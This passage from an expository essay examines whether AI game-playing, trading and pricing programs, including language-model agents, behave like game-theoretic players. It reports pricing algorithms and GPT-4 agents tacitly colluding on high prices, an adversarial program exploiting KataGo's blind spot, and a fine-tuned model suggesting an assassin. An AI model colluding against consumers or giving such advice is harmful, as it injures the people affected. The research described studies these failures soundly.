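| Program | Against a perfect opponent | Against Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
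| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| Cepheus | 1 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, although a perfect opponent could have won 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than the 2008 version did, but it was much more exploitable. Anyone judging by match results alone would have thought the newer version was closer to equilibrium.

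### Games too large to solve

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount they have, which makes the game far too large for the method behind Cepheus. Researchers instead solved simplified versions with only a few bet sizes. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested several programs built this way and found that an opponent using a simple search for weaknesses could win more than three big blinds per hand from them, which is more than the programs would have lost by folding every hand.

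Newer programs compute their strategy during play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes one that beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker competition, by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 150,000 hands. A strong professional wins about 50 thousandths per hand. Provost and colleagues say their program's exploitability is close to zero, but the match could not establish this. They also point out that playing against their program reveals actions that a good player would never take but, as with the faulty robot, not actions that an opponent takes too often or too rarely.

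Self-play has also worked in other games with hidden information. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego, where players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. Ataraxos learned by playing itself, and its training cost only a few thousand dollars. During a game, it estimates what the hidden pieces are and searches for a good move. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play the strategy game Generals.io, rewarding it only for winning. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Even an equilibrium strategy can lose individual games when information is hidden, so the program's losses don't show that it departs from equilibrium.

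But superhuman results don't show that a program is close to equilibrium either. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games. Their program did not play Go especially well, but it led KataGo into a particular kind of blunder, and human experts could copy the method. KataGo's objective was simply to win, and it played well against ordinary opponents despite this weakness.

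### Hotel prices in a trading competition

In each game of the 2002 Trading Agent Competition, eight programs acted as travel agents. Each bought flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets for eight clients, and its score was the value of the clients' trips minus what it spent. Two hotels each auctioned 16 rooms a night for four nights. Flight prices tended to rise, so programs had reason to settle on travel dates early, before anyone knew what the rooms would cost.

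*Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Reeves and colleagues, 2011) compared the programs' forecasts of room prices at the start of 60 games. Of the thirteen programs that made forecasts, ten relied on averages from earlier games and two used machine learning. Only Walverine, Wellman and colleagues' own entry, calculated equilibrium prices. It assumed each client would take the best trip available at the going prices. It then raised the price of any night on which clients wanted more than 16 rooms, lowered the price if they wanted fewer, and repeated this until demand roughly matched supply. Walverine knew only its own eight clients' preferences, so it used average demand for the other 56.

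Walverine used no data from earlier games, but it forecast prices about as well as the best machine-learning program and significantly better than all the others. Wellman and colleagues measured the average value a client would lose by choosing a trip based on the forecast prices instead of the actual ones. The loss was 38 points for Walverine, and it rose to 48 when Walverine had to forecast without each game's flight prices. Cheap flights on a given day draw more clients to the hotels on the nights around it, and the equilibrium calculation captures this effect without learning it from past games.

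None of the other programs reasoned about equilibrium, but they all tried to find their clients good trips at low prices, which was enough to produce roughly the demand that the model assumes. The model's equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply meets demand when every buyer takes prices as given. It isn't a Nash equilibrium among the eight programs, each of which could influence prices, so we can infer little from the model's success about whether any program was best-responding to the others.

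Good forecasts did not guarantee good results. Walverine came fifth of the eight finalists, and the winner, WhiteBear, used historical averages. *RoxyBot-06* (2014) compares the model's equilibrium prices with actual prices in the finals from 2002 to 2006. The match seemed to improve in 2004 and 2005 but worsened in 2006. The paper gives no explanation except that the outcome depends heavily on which programs take part.

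### Traders that choose at random

Markets can come close to equilibrium even if the traders don't reason at all. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder reported on computer traders that made random bids and offers in the kind of open market that Vernon Smith had studied with people. The programs followed only one rule, never to trade at a loss. They captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade on average, compared with about 98% for human traders. Without the rule, they did much worse.

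A small example shows why the rule has such a large effect. A seller has one item, which cost 2, and asks a random price between 2 and 10. One buyer values the item at 10 and another values it at 4, and each bids a random amount up to their own value. The market picks one of the buyers at random, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. If not, the market draws a new buyer, bid and asking price.

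In each attempt, the buyer with the higher value succeeds with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.0625, so the item goes to the buyer who values it more about 86% of the time. The expected gain is about 0.865 × 8 + 0.135 × 2 = 7.2, or 90% of the maximum of 8. The ban on losses keeps the low-value buyer out of most trades, although neither buyer is trying to make a profit.

An efficient market is therefore weak evidence that its traders are rational. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that prices among Gode and Sunder's random traders approach the equilibrium only when the supply and demand curves have certain shapes. An experimenter testing whether traders are rational should choose a market in which random trading would lead to a price other than the equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues compared their equilibrium model with averages and machine learning, but not with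 a market of random traders serving the same clients.

### Bidding wars in search advertising

The sawtooth bidding cycles that David Parkes recalled from early search advertising are harder to reconcile with a one-shot equilibrium. Suppose a page has two advertising positions, bringing 200 and 100 clicks an hour. Advertisers bid in whole cents and pay their bid for each click. Advertiser A values a click at $8, B values one at $5, and a third always bids $2.

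B can take the lower position by bidding $2.01, which earns it 100 × $2.99 = $299 an hour. A then needs to bid only $2.02 for the top position. But B would earn almost $600 there by bidding $2.03, so it outbids A, and A outbids B in turn. The bids climb until B would have to pay $3.51 for the top position, where it would earn only $298. B then drops back to $2.01, A drops to $2.02, and the cycle repeats.

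No pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium in this example. The one-shot game has a mixed equilibrium, but here each bid follows predictably from the last. Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky found similar sawtooth patterns in records of search-advertising bids from 2002 and 2003. The rule "make the best reply to the current bids" explains such a pattern far better than the one-shot equilibrium does.

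The test is less clean than the one in poker because researchers could see the bids but not what a click was worth to each advertiser. Some advertisers may also have had targets for their return on spending, which would have changed the price at which they dropped out.

### Pricing by Q-learning

Simulations of pricing programs avoid this problem, since the experimenter writes the payoffs. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and leave their prices to Q-learning programs. In each period both programs choose one of 15 prices at the same time. They remember only the last pair of prices, so there are 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price. For each combination, a program keeps an estimate of the profit to come, which it updates whenever that combination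 occurs:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

Here α is the speed of learning, and δ = 0.95 is the weight on future payoffs. The programs choose at random at first, then do so less and less often.

Each unit costs 1 to make. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm charges about 1.47 and earns 0.22 per potential customer. If they maximised their joint profit, each would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34. But against a rival that charges 1.92, a firm can earn 0.41 by cutting its price to 1.66, so the one-shot model predicts that high prices won't last.

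They did last. Across a wide range of learning speeds and amounts of exploration, average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the one-shot equilibrium to the joint maximum. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, almost regardless of the size of the original cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's total discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average, and was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. After a small cut, both programs reduced their prices further, which would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point.

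In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, both programs played exact best responses in the situations that actually arose in about half of the 1,000 sessions. Across all sessions, switching to a best response would have gained a program only about 0.2%. The programs had therefore come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, but they were rarely in equilibrium in every situation that could have arisen, which is unsurprising for programs that learn by trial and error.

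Repeated-game theory also predicts when high prices should disappear. A firm that undercuts the joint maximum gains about 0.07 once. If its rival then charges the one-shot price forever, the firm loses about 0.11 in every later period, so undercutting pays only if δ is below about 0.4. When Calvano and colleagues reduced δ to 0.35, the extra profit fell from 85% to 16% of the maximum. Up to 12 of those 16 points could come from the gaps between the available prices. Programs with no memory, which can't punish a price cut, also earned little extra. However, profits began to fall long before δ reached 0.4 and rose slightly again as it approached zero, which fits the theory less well.

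More competitors reduced collusion but didn't end it. The extra profit was 64% of the maximum with three firms and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments, people rarely colluded without talking with three sellers and almost never with four, although some later experiments found more collusion.

The programs learned very slowly. With moderate settings, they took 850,000 periods on average to settle down, or more than 19 months at one price change a minute.

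### Collusion or a failure to explore

Prices may also be high because the programs haven't learned to compete. Abada and Lambin (2020) simulated programs that buy, store and sell a good, as the operator of a large battery does with electricity. The programs received only past market prices and their own payoffs, but they soon reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. Hadfield and Koh report that forcing the programs to explore more moved prices towards the competitive level. They also describe a study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji of a simulated financial market, where early bad luck can teach programs to avoid aggressive trading. The programs then seldom try it again, so they never learn that it would be profitable.

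A Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 shows how cooperation can arise without punishment. Two programs have no memory of past moves and keep only one estimate for each action. They start out cooperating and explore occasionally.

1. Each time one program tries defection, it gets 4, so its estimate for defection rises until it prefers to defect.
2. The other program now gets 0 for cooperating, and soon defects too.
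3. Both now get 1, so their estimates for defection fall. Their estimates for cooperation hardly change, because they rarely cooperate.
4. Both return to cooperation at about the same time, and get 3 again.

Neither program is best-responding, since defection is dominant. The cycle depends on both programs changing their actions at almost the same time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) tested this in a pricing game by varying how often two memoryless programs updated their prices simultaneously. Prices were higher when updates coincided more often, and there was hardly any collusion when they rarely coincided. At high rates of exploration, average prices rose for a different reason. The programs picked more prices at random, and many of those were high.

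Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept that programs sometimes reach high prices in markets designed to make collusion impossible. They call this spurious collusion, and examine how the amount and type of exploration affect whether programs learn genuine collusion. In late 2024, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, wrote that the causes of the high prices were still under investigation, and that candidates included punishment strategies and numerical biases.

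Recent theory makes it unlikely that too little exploration explains every case. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies programs that remember one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and never stop exploring. Under some conditions, which the paper predicts fairly accurately, these programs still spend most of their time on cooperative strategies. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that neural-network programs can learn collusive strategies faster than Q-learning, but only in some runs.

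Each explanation therefore seems to be right for some programs. Forcing a price cut and watching how a program responds helps show which explanation applies to it, as does calculating the program's best response. The programs with memory in the 2020 study did well on both tests, while programs without memory can't respond to a price cut.

It is less clear whether firms would install such programs. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) points out that many simulations count only the profits programs end up with and ignore any lost to exploration during learning. A real firm would lose money while its program experimented, and might choose a different program. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations after 2017, but outsiders don't know what those programs were maximising, so the evidence can't be used to test a model with known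 payoffs.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Are interests opposed? | How the program got its strategy | Can it respond to earlier play? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus at limit hold'em | Completely | By solving the game | Only within a hand | Equilibrium, almost exactly |
| KataGo at Go | Completely | By learning | Only within a game | Superhuman play with a serious weakness |
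| Travel agents | Partly | By various methods | Within a game | Prices near supply and demand, in some years |
| Search advertisers | Partly | By a bidding rule | Yes | Cycles instead of a one-shot equilibrium |
| Q-learners with memory | Partly | By learning | Yes | Near an equilibrium of the repeated game |
| Q-learners without memory | Partly | By learning | No | Depends on exploration and timing |

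Game-theoretic recommendations are strongest in two-player zero-sum games, because an equilibrium strategy there is safe against any opponent. This guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players, although the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. When interests are only partly opposed, a repeated game can have many equilibria, so a modeller who is sure that two pricing programs will reach an equilibrium still can't predict whether they will charge 1.50 or 1.90.

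A game's solution covers every position, but a learning program's play depends on what it learned in training. KataGo blundered in positions that had rarely come up in its training, and the Q-learners were furthest from best responses in situations that their usual play never reached.

Most of these cases differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the table how much each difference matters. The pricing simulations come closest to a controlled test, because Calvano and colleagues removed either the programs' memory or the weight they gave future profits, and left everything else the same. In both cases prices fell close to the one-shot equilibrium. Before using a one-shot model, a modeller should therefore check whether the program's inputs include the other players' past moves and whether its objective counts future payoffs.

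## Checking the model against language-model agents

A modeller can find a pricing program's objective in its code. But most AI agents in use in 2026 act through a large language model, and nothing in their code ranks outcomes. To treat such an agent as a player, a modeller first has to check that some payoff function fits its choices, and then infer that function from them, as economists do with people.

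### Why a prompt or a training reward is not a payoff function

An owner can put a payoff table in the prompt and tell the agent to maximise its own payoff. The table becomes part of the text from which the model computes the probability of each next token. The model may work out expected payoffs in its written reasoning, but nothing makes it do so or act on the answer. In Foster's version of matching pennies, models often calculated the equilibrium correctly but settled on one action anyway.

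A training reward isn't a payoff function either. Hadfield and Koh describe how developers first train a model to predict the next word, then adjust it towards answers that human evaluators are likely to score highly. Developers often add hidden instructions and filters too. The training reward applies to answers, not to the results of a game, and the agent doesn't calculate it when it acts. If evaluators liked fair-minded answers, the model may split $100 evenly whatever payoffs the table in the prompt lists.

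Training of this kind usually relies on a separate reward model, which gives each answer a single score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this forces the reward model's preferences to be consistent. The language model trained on those scores may still have inconsistent preferences.

### Consistency across budgets

Suppose an agent has 100 points to spend on meat and tomatoes. When meat costs 1 point a unit and tomatoes cost 2, it buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. When meat costs 2 and tomatoes cost 1, it buys 40 of meat and 20 of tomatoes. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for 80 points and had 20 left over. No payoff function that rises with each good is consistent with both choices.

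The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including longer chains of them. Sydney Afriat's theorem implies that a set of choices obeys this axiom if and only if some well-behaved payoff function fits them all. Afriat also proposed a score for how close choices come to obeying it, based on how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. The agent in the example scores 0.8, and a consistent one scores 1.

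Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for itself or for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans, whom they split between three ways of presenting the choices. These were the average scores:

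| | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, standard wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, list of 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each version contained no contradictions, whereas 99.9% of simulated random choosers contradicted themselves. Consistency dropped when prices were given as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". This rewording left every budget unchanged, so a payoff function over bundles can't explain the drop. People also became less consistent when the prices were reworded, but by less.

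A high score can be easy to get. An agent that always spends half its points on each good gets a perfect score, because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that tests with two goods and few budgets give an agent few chances to contradict itself. More budgets make the test harder for people too. In data that *GARP-EFM* (2026) analyses, only 20 of 154 consumers made fully consistent choices across 50 budgets. *Revealed Rationality* also cites a study by Wen in which giving models a role, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", made them substantially less consistent.

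### Utilities fitted to pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome *x* varies randomly around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

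Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is one half, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of all sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets. The largest models' utilities for gambles also came closer to the average utility of the possible results, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires them to equal.

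Mazeika and colleagues then asked the models open questions, such as which painting in a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many options, but a game theorist who assumed the models always maximise utility would often predict the wrong choice.

Their results also cast doubt on the usual assumption in repeated games that players discount payoffs by the same factor δ for each period of delay. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later fitted a hyperbolic curve much better, as people's choices often do. Suppose an agent counts a payoff *n* months away as worth 1/(1 + *n*/4) of its amount. It prefers $110 in 13 months to $100 in 12, but a year later it prefers $100 at once to $110 in a month, a reversal that no single δ can describe.

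### Preferences that change with the question

In one of Mazeika and colleagues' best-known results, GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries using two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

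Both results can be true if the model favors some countries when it has to choose but has learned to answer neutrally when it can. An agent that must send an ambulance to one of two places can't answer neutrally, so the forced choice may predict its behavior better. If the agent can ask its owner, the five-point scale may be the better predictor.

Khan and colleagues found similar instability in five models' answers to survey questions. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted the models' answers by more than countries typically differ in human surveys. They also had models compare job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural style. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in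 narrow settings, and they don't conclude that such measurements are worthless.

Tests of newer models show which parts of a payoff function are stable. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments in June 2026. For each option, the prompt gave the expected return μ and the standard deviation σ, and the model had to answer with a single token. Buchanan and Foster described the preferences with the function

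*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one option returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. With returns written as decimals, the second is better when β is below 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.7.

The models nearly always preferred an option with both a higher return and less risk, and their rankings contained almost no cycles. All twelve were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so an owner who chooses a model also chooses an attitude to risk. However, reordering two options, or adding a third that was worse than both, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the two to the other.

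Such shifts matter most when a choice is close. Within a single prompt, a model picks tokens by the quantal response formula, with its internal scores in place of payoffs and precision equal to one divided by the temperature. If being listed first adds 0.5 to an option's score, the order decides which of two options is more likely when their scores otherwise differ by 0.2, but has little effect when they differ by 3. The formula can fit any set of choice probabilities within one prompt, so a payoff function explains something only if the scores stay the same across prompts.

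Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related problem when models estimate how much a person would pay for things. If a lamp is worth $50 to someone and a clock $30, a $20 payment should make up the difference in a swap. The models' valuations of items and their answers about swaps didn't match closely enough for any single utility function to reproduce both.

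A modeller can have more confidence in a prediction that needs only a ranking of outcomes, such as which strategy is dominant, than in the probabilities of a mixed equilibrium. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of new pairwise choices across seven recent language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. But the paper also describes a "utility-behavior gap", in which the preferences that models express in such choices do not act as incentives.

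### Play in the beauty contest and repeated games

Early language models played strategic games badly. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that in a contest to guess two-thirds of the average guess, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50, as a player who does no strategic reasoning would. Hadfield and Koh recount that GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in one set of 2024 tests, scored only 33% better than guessing on strategic problems.

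Later models chose much lower numbers. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues ran sixteen versions of the contest with five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, and collected 50 answers from each model in each version. When the target was two-thirds of the average, people in the original experiment guessed 36.7 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.8 to 22.2. Larger Llama models guessed closer to the equilibrium of 0 than smaller ones did.

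Being closer to equilibrium didn't make these guesses better against people. Two-thirds of 36.7 is about 24.5, so the model with the highest average would have come closest to the target. A guess of 2.8 could still make sense for a model that expects very sophisticated opponents. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) suggests a way to test this, by changing only whether the prompt describes the opponents as humans or other AI models.

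Alekseenko and colleagues also tried the contest with two players, where 0 is a dominant strategy. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so a player who picks 0 can't lose. The models picked low numbers, but none explained in its reasoning why 0 is dominant. They also chose higher numbers when prompted to be angry, as angry people do. An instruction to be angry wouldn't change the choice of a program that maximises a written payoff unless the program's payoffs or beliefs depended on that instruction.

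Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, compared language-model agents with people in far more games. They generated 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play one each. GPT-4o without special instructions predicted people's choices poorly. Agents with instructions based on level-*k* reasoning, which Manning and Horton had tuned on earlier human data, gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the agents without instructions did, and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium did. Both sets of agents used the same model and differed only in their instructions, so a modeller has to treat the prompt as part of the player.

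Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it kept defecting after its partner defected once, even if the partner returned to cooperation. It also had trouble taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. It did better when the researchers told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

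### Bargaining and pricing

In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrinks with each delay. If it shrinks by 10% each time, the first player should offer to keep 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%, and the other should accept at once. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Deng and colleagues in which language models' bargaining matched this theory qualitatively. They also cite a study by Zhu and colleagues that found that some models got much better deals than others. Two owners with the same goal may therefore get different results because they use different models.

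Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested language models as pricing agents. In markets like the one in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, agents based on GPT-4 soon charged more than the one-shot equilibrium price without being told to collude. Each run lasted only 300 periods, far fewer than the Q-learning programs needed for their strategies to stabilize. The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

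Seemingly harmless changes in the instructions also greatly affected prices. The costs, demand and profits were the same in each case, so a model based only on the firms' profits can't predict the difference. The wording may have helped select one of the many prices that a repeated game can support.

### A proof that reasoning agents can approach equilibrium

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks when language-model agents will reach an equilibrium of a repeated game without special training. Kang assumes that these agents act more like samplers than exact maximisers of expected utility. Each agent randomly picks one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and plans the best response to it.

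This can be worse than responding to all the hypotheses together, but Kang proves a limit on the loss. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the hypotheses have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the agent loses at most

1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

An agent that gives one hypothesis a probability of 90% and another 10% loses at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it loses at most about 0.02.

The result for sampling agents assumes that each agent considers a finite list of strategies for its opponent, including the true one. It also assumes that, as play goes on, the agent rules out every hypothesis that would lead it to a different best response, and that it carries out the plan it selects.

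The last assumption excludes games in which every player would get less by committing to its best single action than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. The others are assumed to respond to the commitment in their own interest. In matching pennies, a player who commits to Heads loses $1, but one who randomises can't be held below 0 on average, so the theorem doesn't apply. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who commits to defection gets 1, which is also the lowest payoff the other player could hold it to, so the theorem does apply.

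The proof has three main steps:

1. Each agent gives some probability to the truth, so its forecasts of what will actually happen become accurate. This is Kalai and Lehrer's argument about beliefs with a grain of truth.
2. The agent rules out the hypotheses that would mislead it, so its plan comes close to a best response to those forecasts.
3. When every agent nearly best-responds to nearly accurate forecasts, their future play is close to that of a Nash equilibrium.

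Kang proves that, for any margin ε above 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which future play always stays within ε of an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents approach or how long they take. Kang also proves that agents that only predict the next move and respond to it will reach an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

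Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Two copies played each of five games 20 times. Each repetition lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of continuing after round 200 and after each later round. Some copies chose moves directly with their reasoning switched off, some predicted the opponent's next move before choosing, and some used the sampling method.

Between rounds 190 and 200, the agents that predicted or sampled always played actions consistent with some equilibrium. Those that chose directly did so in four of the five games. This shows that a small model can now reach equilibrium play in simple games, but the test was easy to pass. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection counted as success, so two players choosing at random would have succeeded half the time.

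In the second, harder experiment, Kang described a cooperative strategy in the prompt and told the agents to expect their opponents to follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategy was to cooperate and to punish a defection for three rounds. Defecting against a cooperator earned 5 instead of 3 once, but then led to three rounds without the usual 3. The sampling agents followed the cooperative path at least 99.5% of the time in every game, and the other agents never did. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy results, the sampling agents still followed it 73% to 79% of the time, while the others followed it at most 15% of the time.

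The success of the sampling agents is limited evidence about language models. The language model supplied only the agent's beliefs, by guessing the opponent's strategy from a list. Ordinary code then simulated the agent's possible replies and chose the one that maximised an explicit payoff function. The lists were also short, and Kang built them so that wrong hypotheses would soon fail. Companies whose agents meet in a real market can't count on the rival's strategy being on their list.

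### Textbook behaviour without a known objective

Hadfield and Koh observe that language-model agents in experiments often behave like the expected-utility maximisers in economics textbooks, yet nobody can be sure what the agents are maximising.

Both can be true because a consistency test shows only that some payoff function fits the choices tested. Many functions can fit those choices but predict different choices in other situations. For example, Buchanan and Foster's formula may predict how a model invests, but it doesn't cover whether the model would lie to a customer. Hadfield and Koh also point out that the models were trained on economics textbooks and articles, so they may behave most like textbook agents when a task resembles a textbook problem.

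Training can also change behaviour far outside the area it was meant for. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write code with security flaws. When a user mentioned trouble with their spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin, which it hadn't done before the training. A payoff function fitted to its programming choices would not have predicted this.

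Hadfield and Koh add that researchers know little about whether these agents have stable beliefs. Kang cites work by Yamin and colleagues in which language models' decisions didn't fit the probabilities the same models had output. So, as with people, researchers can't tell from a failed prediction whether the game-theoretic model is wrong about the agent's beliefs or its payoffs.

### When a modeller can still use a payoff function

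The case for applying a game-theoretic model is strongest when code outside the language model maximises utility, as in Kang's sampling agents. The modeller can then take the payoffs from that code and needs to test only the beliefs that the language model supplies. Fine-tuning can also help. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its investment choices closely matched those levels.

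For other agents, a fitted payoff function applies only to one version of a model, with one set of instructions and tools, in the kind of situation where the modeller tested it. If the owner updates the model or edits the prompt, the modeller has to test the function again.

The first check is to change things that shouldn't matter. The modeller can reverse the order of the options, reword the prices, add an option that is worse than the rest, and offer a neutral answer if the real task allows one. If the agent's choice stays the same, the difference in payoffs is probably large enough to rely on. If it changes, the modeller should predict the probability of each action instead of a single choice, and estimate those probabilities with the agent's actual prompt.

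The modeller should then test whether payoffs estimated from an agent's simple choices predict its behaviour in a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design for this, with fifteen choice tests whose results researchers can compare with the preferences they infer from strategic play. The modeller can also vary what the agent knows about its opponent while keeping the payoffs fixed. If a pricing agent charges more after reading that its rival is "a respected family firm", the modeller needs to find out whether the description changed the agent's forecast of the rival's prices or its willingness to undercut them.
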